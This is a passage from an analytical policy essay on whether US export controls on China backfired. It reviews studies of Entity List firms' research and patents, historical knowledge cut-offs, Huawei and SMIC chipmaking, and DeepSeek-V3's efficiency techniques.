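Other studies of the Entity List disagree even about whether firms put more effort into research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that being put on the list raised research intensity, or research spending relative to firm size, by 16.58% in the following year among manufacturers traded on China's stock exchanges. Research intensity can rise even if spending does not. The study also found little or no benefit to innovation output, and in some estimates a negative effect.

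Hayakawa and Yang found no significant rise in research spending or research intensity among firms on the Entity List. They used data on publicly listed manufacturers and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022, and compared firms on the Entity List with others that had similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and government subsidies. This matching matters because American officials tended to pick productive, heavily subsidised firms, which might have raised their research spending anyway.

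Hayakawa and Yang suspect that earlier studies found higher intensity only because sanctioned firms shrank. Judging by their own numbers, shrinkage does not seem to explain the whole increase. If research spending stays the same and assets fall by 6%, the ratio of research to assets rises by 1/0.94 − 1, or about 6.4%, which is well short of 16.58%. The rest could come from the different samples, from the lack of matching in the study by Hu and colleagues, or from a real increase that Hayakawa and Yang's method could not detect. They had few firms and could follow them for only a year after the year of listing, so a result indistinguishable from zero does not rule out a moderate rise.

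The Chinese government plays a role in both studies. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, mainly for firms that faced a presumption of refusal. Firms whose licence applications American officials judged case by case built up their inventories instead, presumably to prepare for stricter rules. Stockpiles can keep research going for a while, so the full effect of a denial may appear only after they run out.

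Subsidies also make any increase in research harder to interpret. If the government takes money from unlisted firms to support listed ones, research at the listed firms will rise relative to the others even if the country does no more research overall. Difference-in-differences would count this as a gain. The method would also miss a real increase if alarm led all of Chinese industry to invest more, because research would rise at affected and unaffected firms alike.

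*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) examines 2,891 manufacturers on China's stock exchanges between 2015 and 2023. Firms subject to American controls applied for many more patents, but the quality of the patents fell, judging by the rate of fast-track grants. The decline was concentrated in state-owned firms and in fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour, although applications rose in favoured and unfavoured fields alike. One reading is that state-owned firms wanted to show the government that they were responding, and found it easier to file more applications than to make better inventions.

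This seems to contradict the fall in applications that Cao and colleagues reported, but the samples overlap only partly. Cao and colleagues looked at earlier additions to the list and included firms not traded on stock exchanges. They also counted a whole corporate group as affected when one member was added. Huawei, for example, had 68 affiliates listed in 2019. The studies agree better on quality. Cao and colleagues found a larger fall after adjusting for it, *Trading Quality for Quantity?* also found a decline, and Hu and colleagues found more research effort but few results from it.

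In the earlier example of a method that takes 24 months to rediscover, a 16.58% rise in effort would cut the net delay from 18 months to about 14.6, and a 49.1% rise would cut it to about 10.1. Effort would have to more than quadruple for the controls to backfire in that example, and no estimate for research spending comes close to that.

### What patents leave out

Patents are popular with researchers because governments publish them for almost every country and year. They record the application date, the inventors' names and the field, so an economist can see who worked with whom and on what. Research spending measures only what a firm puts in, but it responds faster to a shock, as Hayakawa and Yang point out, because a project may take years to produce a patent application.

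Neither measure shows when a firm reached a particular capability. Suppose a Chinese company loses access to an American machine and patents ten parts for a domestic replacement. The patent count rises by ten whether the replacement is better than the American machine or five years behind it. If the company could have kept buying the American machine, it might have spent the money on something more useful and patented nothing. A higher patent count is therefore reasonable evidence that the controls induced effort, but weak evidence that they backfired.

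Patent counts can also miss successful rediscovery. Chinese law denies a patent to anything that was already public at home or abroad. A firm that works out how to make a component described in an old American patent may gain a great deal, but it cannot patent the same invention. A firm that rediscovers a method its foreign rival has kept secret might be able to patent it, but would then have to publish the details. If it keeps the method secret instead, the rediscovery will not appear in patent records.

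That is a serious limitation for AI. Developers seldom patent their best training methods, partly because outsiders would struggle to prove that a competitor had used one. If a control on AI knowledge led Chinese laboratories to find twice as many training techniques, the number of patents might barely change. A rise in AI patents could also come from applications that have little to do with how well the models work.

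Adjusting patent counts for citations helps account for quality, but recent patents have had less time to attract citations, and inventors tend to cite work from their own country. Cao and colleagues correct for these tendencies by comparing patents of the same age, field and office, but they cannot correct for changes in citing habits caused by the conflict itself. If American inventors stop reading or citing the patents of listed Chinese firms, those patents will look worse even if the inventions are as good as before.

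### Scientists cut off after 1914

Research on scientists comes closer to measuring the loss of knowledge, because most scientists depend on foreign work mainly for ideas. The First World War is the clearest case. Before 1914, scientists in Germany, Britain, France and the United States read one another's journals and met at international conferences. The war divided the Allies from Germany and the other Central Powers. After it ended, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies into the mid-1920s, excluding them from conferences and new international associations.

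Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how the division affected research. They first confirmed that less knowledge was passing between the two sides. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. They then compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. This comparison removes the effects of wartime disruptions that affected all scientists equally.

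The scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents, which suggests that the loss affected practical technology as well as basic science. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, so a small number of outstanding papers seem to have mattered far more than the bulk of research.

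This is the strongest statistical evidence that withholding knowledge slows the people cut off from it. Scientists had strong reasons to replace the missing ideas themselves, but those who depended on foreign work still produced less. The measures of output are better than a simple patent count, although each still depends partly on what other scientists noticed and valued.

Unlike modern controls, the war and the boycott interrupted access to published science as well as personal contact. A Chinese AI researcher can still download almost any American paper on the day it appears. A control on unpublished methods would therefore take away less than the scientists of 1914 lost, unless the leading laboratories also stopped publishing. But if the best few ideas account for most of the value, as the comparison between the top 1% and the top 3% suggests, withholding only those could still do considerable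 damage.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Prosecutors also pursued academics over undisclosed Chinese funding, and many researchers became wary of working with colleagues in China. The initiative mainly affected partnerships and left published research open. The department ended it in 2022.

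*Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compares Chinese researchers who had published with Americans before the China Initiative with those who had not. After the Initiative began, the quality of the first group's work fell relative to the second's. The decline was greater among the most productive researchers and in fields where the United States was dominant. The first group also moved away from American co-authors and towards more basic research.

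These results strengthen the case that lost partners explain some of the fall in patents among listed firms. The Chinese scientists' work suffered after they lost easy access to experienced collaborators, even though they were not on a trade blacklist, had not lost half their revenue, and could still read American papers. But the Covid-19 pandemic stopped most travel from early 2020, so it is hard to tell how much of the later decline came from the Initiative. The pandemic disrupted partnerships with other countries too, but China's border closures lasted unusually long.

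American scientists also suffered. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 113,000 of them around the time that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Researchers with collaborators in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries, especially when the study took the influence of their papers into account. Cao and colleagues similarly found that, in the affected fields, American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors applied for fewer patents relative to those that had not.

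The flow of published ideas may also have weakened. Cao and colleagues describe research by Flynn and others, who found that Chinese scientists became less likely to cite American papers than British ones from 2016 onwards. American scientists did not cite Chinese work any less. Chinese researchers could still read the American papers, so the change probably came from fewer personal contacts or from a reluctance to be seen relying on American work. If either explanation is right, know-how can stop spreading even when nobody makes it secret.

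### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Controls on knowledge can also slow innovation in the country that imposes them. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

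Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that remained open. The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made it harder for inventors to turn their work into products. They led to less follow-on invention by others, because American engineers could not build on ideas they had never seen, even those from nearby companies.

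Gross's study concerns how the secrecy orders affected American progress. It does not show how much they delayed Germany or Japan, which had little time to copy a new American technology before the war ended. Both effects change the size of a technological lead. If secrecy delays a rival by six months but also slows the leader by two, the lead grows by only four months. If it slows the leader by more than six months, the lead shrinks even if the rival makes no extra effort.

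## Did sanctions strengthen Huawei and Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei is often cited as a company that sanctions made stronger. It lost many of its American suppliers in 2019 and access to foreign chip factories in 2020, and many people expected it to decline. By 2025 it was the largest phone maker in China, and it is now the leading Chinese producer of AI processors. But the sanctions backfired only if Huawei and its suppliers ended up in a stronger position than they would have had with continued access to foreign technology. This varies across the industry, because Chinese firms have replaced some foreign technology well and some hardly at all.

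### Nodes, lithography and memory

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, in nanometres. A smaller number generally means a faster, more efficient chip with more transistors in the same area, though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. NDTV's *Huawei Announces New Chip Design Breakthrough* (2026) puts China's most advanced proven process at around 7 nanometres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips for other companies, already produces 2-nanometre chips in volume.

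Much of that gap comes from lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Chinese factories rely on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose shortest wavelength is 193 nanometres. The most advanced factories elsewhere also have extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A DUV machine can still print very fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and may be slightly misaligned with the previous one, which lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work.

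AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Without enough HBM, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. South Korean companies supply most HBM.

### How the controls built up

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the modern controls to April 2018, when the US government restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it designed, but in 2020 the department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying it.

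The obvious replacement was SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, but the United States was already restricting its access to chipmaking equipment. In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to sell SMIC an EUV machine. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List and blocked it from buying equipment needed only for production at 10 nanometres or below, but SMIC could still buy most DUV machines.

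The October 2022 controls applied to all of China. They covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and barred "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar restrictions on chipmaking tools. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory.

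American policy then became less consistent. In January 2026 Washington reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip it had previously kept from China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that this move and Congress's growing interest in restricting rented computing sent mixed signals about US goals. The November 2026 rule on rented computing tightened the controls again.

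### Huawei's phones

Huawei returned to the market for advanced phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60. SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor on a 7-nanometre process without EUV machines. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips.

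The Mate 60 showed that China could make such a chip, but Huawei had already sold phones with 7-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2018 and with 5-nanometre ones in 2020. Its new processor was therefore a generation behind one it had sold three years earlier. Its sales also look smaller than in 2019, when it shipped about 240 million phones. *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 47 million Huawei phones in China in 2025, enough to overtake Apple there.

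Huawei became more independent of foreign suppliers. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* counts 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones in Huawei's Pura 70 phones. This count treats a simple sensor and a memory chip as equal, so it overstates how easily Huawei could do without the five foreign components.

In 2026 Huawei introduced LogicFolding, a more original technique that splits a processor's circuits between two layers of silicon and joins them with more than 50 million tiny connections. This shortens the distance signals travel and fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area. The first phone chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September. Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) gives the chip's density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million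 in the previous model.

When Huawei announced the design in May, analysts were sceptical because of heat, yields, the difficulty of packaging the layers and the lack of any previous large-scale attempt, according to the Greek site Dnews' *Η Huawei ανεβάζει την πίεση σε Nvidia και Apple*. By October Huawei was mass-producing the chip, which partly resolves those doubts for phones. Apple's chips, which TSMC makes on its 2-nanometre process, are still faster on single-core tasks. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, three years after TSMC plans to start mass production at that node.

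LogicFolding is the best example in Chinese chipmaking of a path that a company with full access to TSMC might have neglected. Centrum.cz's *Qualcomm uzavřel licenční dohodu s Huawei, koupí si i její patenty* reports that the American chip designer Qualcomm denied that its patent deal with Huawei concerned LogicFolding. Some media had reported in October 2026 that Qualcomm had licensed the technique and planned to combine it with a modern manufacturing process, which would have been strong evidence that sanctions had pushed Huawei ahead of the leaders in at least one technique. Even if LogicFolding proves useful, companies with EUV machines can fold their designs too, starting from denser layers than SMIC can print.

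### AI processors

AI chips are a better test of the 2022 controls, because those controls were meant to slow Chinese AI. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for its Ascend AI processors before TSMC discovered the fraud and stopped. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so Huawei got enough for roughly a million processors. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that this illegal channel was Huawei's largest source of chips, ahead of Chinese factories.

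Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. The Commerce Department had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 in all of 2025. Huawei shipped more than that in half the year, probably both because American officials underestimated Chinese factories and because many of the processors contained dies from TSMC.

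SMIC makes the dies for the current Ascend 950. The estimated yield of its 7-nanometre process is 26%, against 90% at TSMC, according to figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in Heffernan's market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. At those yields, SMIC has to process about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips of the same size. SMIC is adding capacity, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that its advanced lines would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. The firm concluded that China could make enough processor dies to meet a large domestic demand.

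Weaknesses in memory are harder to offset with quantity. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Epoch AI, an American research group, considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the figure could stay at around 1% through 2028. Most of Huawei's current output therefore seems to depend on foreign memory and slower substitutes.

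Other estimates show a similarly large gap. The Hudson Institute cites a calculation that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American producers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* models a much more generous scenario in which Huawei's output rises from 800,000 processors in 2025 to four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is expanding its own output and improving its chips faster.

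Each of these sources argues for keeping the controls or has been cited by people who do, but the conclusion does not depend on any single one. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease towards 2030, but it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. The controls did not create that whole gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, so Chinese AI chips were already uncompetitive when buyers could freely choose Nvidia's.

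### Market share and actual supply

Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen sharply. It was 34% in the first half of 2026, compared with 28% for Huawei, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu processors, and at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for over 10,000 AI chips each. The research firm TrendForce (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year. The bank UBS thinks domestic products could supply about 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. These forecasts differ partly because analysts define the market differently and can see only some of the sales.

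A rising domestic share does not necessarily mean that China has more computing power than it would have had without sanctions. Suppose Chinese companies used to buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones a month. If they now buy 10 foreign chips and 20 equally good domestic ones, the domestic share has risen from 10% to 67%, but the total has fallen by 70%. In reality, China's supply has grown, but part of Huawei's larger share comes from Nvidia's absence.

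Market shares also leave out much of the computing that Chinese laboratories use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips a further fifth. It estimates the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in October 2026, and it expects about 65% of China's capacity in 2027 to run on American-designed chips.

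Such figures are uncertain because smuggling is concealed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing at the time. That could be consistent with the institute's lower share, because the total has grown so much since. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computing makes up a fifth of the total but a third of what Chinese laboratories can use to train their most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones.

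These numbers matter for the backfire argument because Chinese laboratories have largely gone around the chip controls, yet people often cite their good models as proof that China has overcome them. A Chinese model trained on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia is evidence of a leaky embargo but provides little evidence about Huawei.

### Where the skill came from

Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers supplied advanced Chinese chip plants with expertise as well as machines. They helped with planning, installation, repairs and troubleshooting, and trained the plants' staff. Industry sources told CSIS that some also did contract research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients. Chinese toolmakers could also hire American experts and buy American parts.

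The rule on US persons ended most of this help for advanced plants, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories within days. Of all the chip controls, this one comes closest to a control on know-how. CSIS looked for its effects in the research spending of China's eight largest publicly traded toolmakers. Spending had grown very fast since 2015 and kept growing after 2022, though somewhat more slowly. One possible explanation, according to CSIS, is that the controls of 2018–2020 made China more determined without cutting off expert help, while the later ones made that help scarce when China's determination could hardly increase further.

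The slowdown may have other causes. Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy foreign machines before the next round of controls, and this may have reduced orders for domestic ones. The data also leave out Huawei's new toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be spending heavily. Still, the spending figures show no sign of a boom that started with the controls.

China found other sources of expertise by recruiting former ASML employees. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a former ASML employee who had stolen trade secrets was working for Huawei. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine at a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* adds that the team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines obtained on secondary markets. The prototype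 produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype shows that it is hard to keep tacit knowledge in one country when experienced people are willing to move. The US-persons rule did not cover engineers who were not American and had trained in the Netherlands. But even with these engineers, foreign parts and years of work, the team had not reproduced the machine that ASML was ready to sell SMIC in 2019.

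China's 2015 industrial roadmap already set a goal of producing EUV machines domestically before 2030, so if the current EUV project succeeds in 2030, China will be about where its planners hoped to be before the controls existed. Those planners were often too optimistic, though. They also wanted advanced DUV machines from a Chinese supplier before 2025, and the one that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023 has never gone into use. Without the controls, the EUV project would probably have started later or had less money. The controls may therefore have sped up the first Chinese EUV machine but delayed the chips that SMIC could have made with a Dutch one.

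### Customers who had no choice

The best argument that the controls backfired is Baums's point about customers, who had long preferred foreign products. The Chinese government had pressed them for decades to buy Chinese chips and tools. In their CSIS paper on localization, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls achieved what this pressure had not. Buyers now feared losing their foreign suppliers, so they had a commercial reason to help domestic ones improve.

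Their strongest numbers are for chipmaking machines. Before the controls tightened, Chinese machines made up only 10–15% of China's market, despite years of subsidies. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. It is about 40% in etching and in depositing thin films, two important steps in chipmaking. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that most of these machines seem to go to factories making older kinds of chips.

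The threat of losing access to American technology was enough to make the flash memory maker YMTC start replacing it. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain because it had seen what happened to ZTE and was preparing for the same treatment. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. When controls did reach Chinese flash memory makers, they reversed some of the industry's progress, according to CSIS's 2024 paper.

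Huawei executives credit American policy with part of the change, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Companies that used to prefer American chips now design software and servers for Chinese ones, which could make the change last. A developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend processors has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if Nvidia's chips become available again.

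But stockpiling may exaggerate the sudden rise in the domestic share of chipmaking tools. Between 2022 and 2024 Chinese chipmakers bought far more foreign equipment than they could install, and ASML's chief executive predicted in July 2024 that their purchases would soon fall while they put it to use. When foreign purchases fall, the domestic share rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. In February 2026 China's imports of chipmaking equipment were 24% lower than a year earlier. According to the Taiwanese financial site Anue, Morgan Stanley took this as a sign that domestic machines were replacing foreign ones, but imports would also fall if chipmakers were using equipment they had already stockpiled.

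TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes a widely reported Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that joined Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 arrivals worked on technologies where China depends on foreigners, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in the semiconductor supply chain.

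The trend probably reflects a real shift of money and talent towards chokepoints, but it cannot support the headline. Investors may expect a newly listed company to do well even if its product does not work as well as the foreign one. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, and the accounting firm Deloitte notes that their reviews emphasise fit with national strategies. The government can therefore increase the number of listed chokepoint companies by approving more of them. TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need American hardware also conflicts with estimates that most of China's AI computing will still run on American-designed chips in 2027.

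### The plans that came first

China was trying to replace foreign chips before it created its national chip fund in 2014. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and Made in China 2025 set detailed targets in 2015. Naura, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone, before the Biden administration's controls. By one estimate, China has put $150 billion of public money into the effort since 2014.

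Chinese state funding for chipmaking increased after the controls began. According to the commentary site AI Central, the third round of the national chip fund, in May 2024, was $47.5 billion, more than either of the first two. Some of the increase was surely a response to the controls, because Chinese leaders treated the ZTE affair as proof that they could not rely on foreign suppliers. But the programme was already growing and might have kept growing without the controls. It also fell well short of its own target, with domestic producers supplying about 30% of the chips China used in 2025 instead of 70%.

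CSIS's 2024 paper also compares chipmaking with industries that the United States did not restrict. China now dominates the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them, and the United States never restricted that equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory trained local workers and suppliers, many of whom went on to serve its Chinese competitors. More than 95% of the factory's parts now come from within China. So China can catch up without being denied foreign technology, and foreign firms often speed this up by training local workers and suppliers. The comparison is only suggestive, because solar cells and cars are much easier to master than advanced chips.

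The Chinese government is now partly responsible for the protected market. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, China in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Regulators have reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and telecommunications operators to remove foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027. But in 2026 officials let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy some American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, and they often ignore grey-market imports.

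People who think the controls backfired can reply that Beijing would not have dared to burden its own companies this way if Washington had not first shown that supplies could be cut off. That is plausible, since Beijing had not barred Nvidia before the controls. Still, Huawei's rising share in 2026 reflects both governments' policies, and lifting the American controls would no longer restore the 2021 market.

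Protection may also help Huawei less than it seems to. The Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips to China would do little to slow Chinese chipmaking, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand anyway. If Huawei can sell every processor it makes, keeping Nvidia out does not increase its sales this year. Keeping Nvidia out may raise prices and encourage investment in future capacity, but it cannot provide the memory chips Huawei lacks. Toolmakers and producers of older chips are less constrained by supply, so they probably benefit more from captive customers.

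### Losing chips is different from losing tools

Miller argues that if the Dutch government had let ASML deliver its machine to SMIC in 2019, SMIC would probably have bought many more. The Chinese government would have given it enough money to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western competitors might then have invested less, as they have in older chips. CXMT would also have been better able to make modern memory chips.

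This may be too favourable to SMIC. Intel and Samsung both had EUV machines and still struggled to match TSMC, so owning the equipment is far from enough. But with the machines, SMIC would by now have had several years of practice and help from ASML's engineers. Working without them seems unlikely to have helped SMIC reach its 7-nanometre yield or its next node any sooner.

Miller's argument is about tools, while Shivakumar and colleagues focus mostly on customers. Denying tools and denying customers push Chinese chipmakers in different directions.

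| | Foreign tools on sale | Foreign tools withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips on sale | Good machines, but few willing customers | Poor machines and few willing customers |
| Foreign AI chips withheld | Good machines and captive customers | Captive customers, but poor machines |

A Chinese chipmaker would do best if its customers could not buy foreign chips but it could still buy foreign machines. Conditions were close to this between 2020 and 2022, when Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier and badly needed a Chinese manufacturer, while SMIC could still buy DUV machines and call in American service engineers. SMIC developed its 7-nanometre process in those years. Since October 2022, its customers have been even more eager, but it has had much less foreign help, and its leading process is still a version of the same node.

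On this evidence, backfire is most plausible for Chinese tools that make older chips, where domestic suppliers gained customers and could manage without the most advanced foreign parts. It is least plausible for AI processors, where, by every estimate, China has far less domestic capacity than it needs. Withholding AI methods would bring developers few new customers, so it resembles withholding tools more than withholding chips. The growth of the Ascend business under the chip embargo is therefore little reason to expect controls on methods to backfire. SMIC's difficulties without EUV are a closer parallel, although a good laboratory can rediscover a training method far more easily than anyone can reproduce an EUV machine.

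## Did chip restrictions cause DeepSeek's efficiency gains?

A country short of chips can make up part of the shortage with better methods, so chip restrictions might spur it to develop the know-how that a control on AI knowledge would withhold. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023 and backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight language model that came close to leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that American chip controls had forced the company to become efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that controls meant to slow Chinese AI "may actually be accelerating it".

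DeepSeek published V3's design in unusual detail, which makes it possible to examine which of its techniques the controls can explain.

### The H800

The October 2022 controls kept Nvidia's H100, then its best AI chip, out of China, so Nvidia designed the H800 to sell there instead. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes two ways the H800 is weaker than the H100. It is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training language models. Its NVLink connections, which link chips in the same server, carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China when it tightened the controls in October 2023, so Chinese companies had about a year to buy it.

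Slower links between chips are a handicap. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many. These chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle while they wait for data.

NVLink connects only the eight chips inside a server. Traffic between servers uses a separate network, InfiniBand, at about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip. The H800's reduced NVLink speed did not slow InfiniBand, and most of DeepSeek's cleverest communication software handles traffic between servers.

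### What $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training run, which used 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

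A token is a word or part of a word. On 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. It presumably also excludes the cost of a reasoning model from the company's R1 series, whose skills DeepSeek transferred to V3 during post-training. The total doesn't include salaries or the price of the hardware either. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* values 50,000 chips of this generation at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for the $5.6 million run were worth about $41 million.

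Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he favours strict chip controls. But he is right to object to the popular comparison between the cost of a single DeepSeek training run and the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that he considered better than V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

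### Mixture of experts

V3's largest saving comes from using only a small part of the model for each token. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. In most of V3's layers, a router scores 256 small sub-networks called experts and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that all tokens share. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

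Routers tend to favour a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others with nothing to do. Earlier developers discouraged this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek adds an adjustable number, bᵢ, to each expert's score, sᵢ, and picks the eight experts with the largest

sᵢ + bᵢ

After each training step, it lowers b for overloaded experts and raises b for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

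The mixture-of-experts design does not depend on the H800. The technical report traces it to papers from 2017 and 2021, several of them by Google researchers who had no trouble getting chips. DeepSeek's own version, with smaller and more numerous experts, dates from 2024. The design makes slow links more of a problem, because a token's experts may be on several servers. In V3, communication between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. A company worried mainly about its links would have had good reason to choose another design, so this one looks more like a response to an overall shortage of computing power.

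### Multi-head latent attention

As a language model writes, it uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token it stores "keys", which help it find relevant passages, and "values", which hold their content. This key-value cache can fill a chip's memory when the text is long or there are many users.

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed summary and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

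c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of a token, c is the summary, k and v are the keys and values, and the W's are matrices learned in training. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value, so a conventional design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, with 512 for the summary and 64 for the token's position. Over 61 layers, at two bytes a number, V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 4 megabytes for the conventional design.

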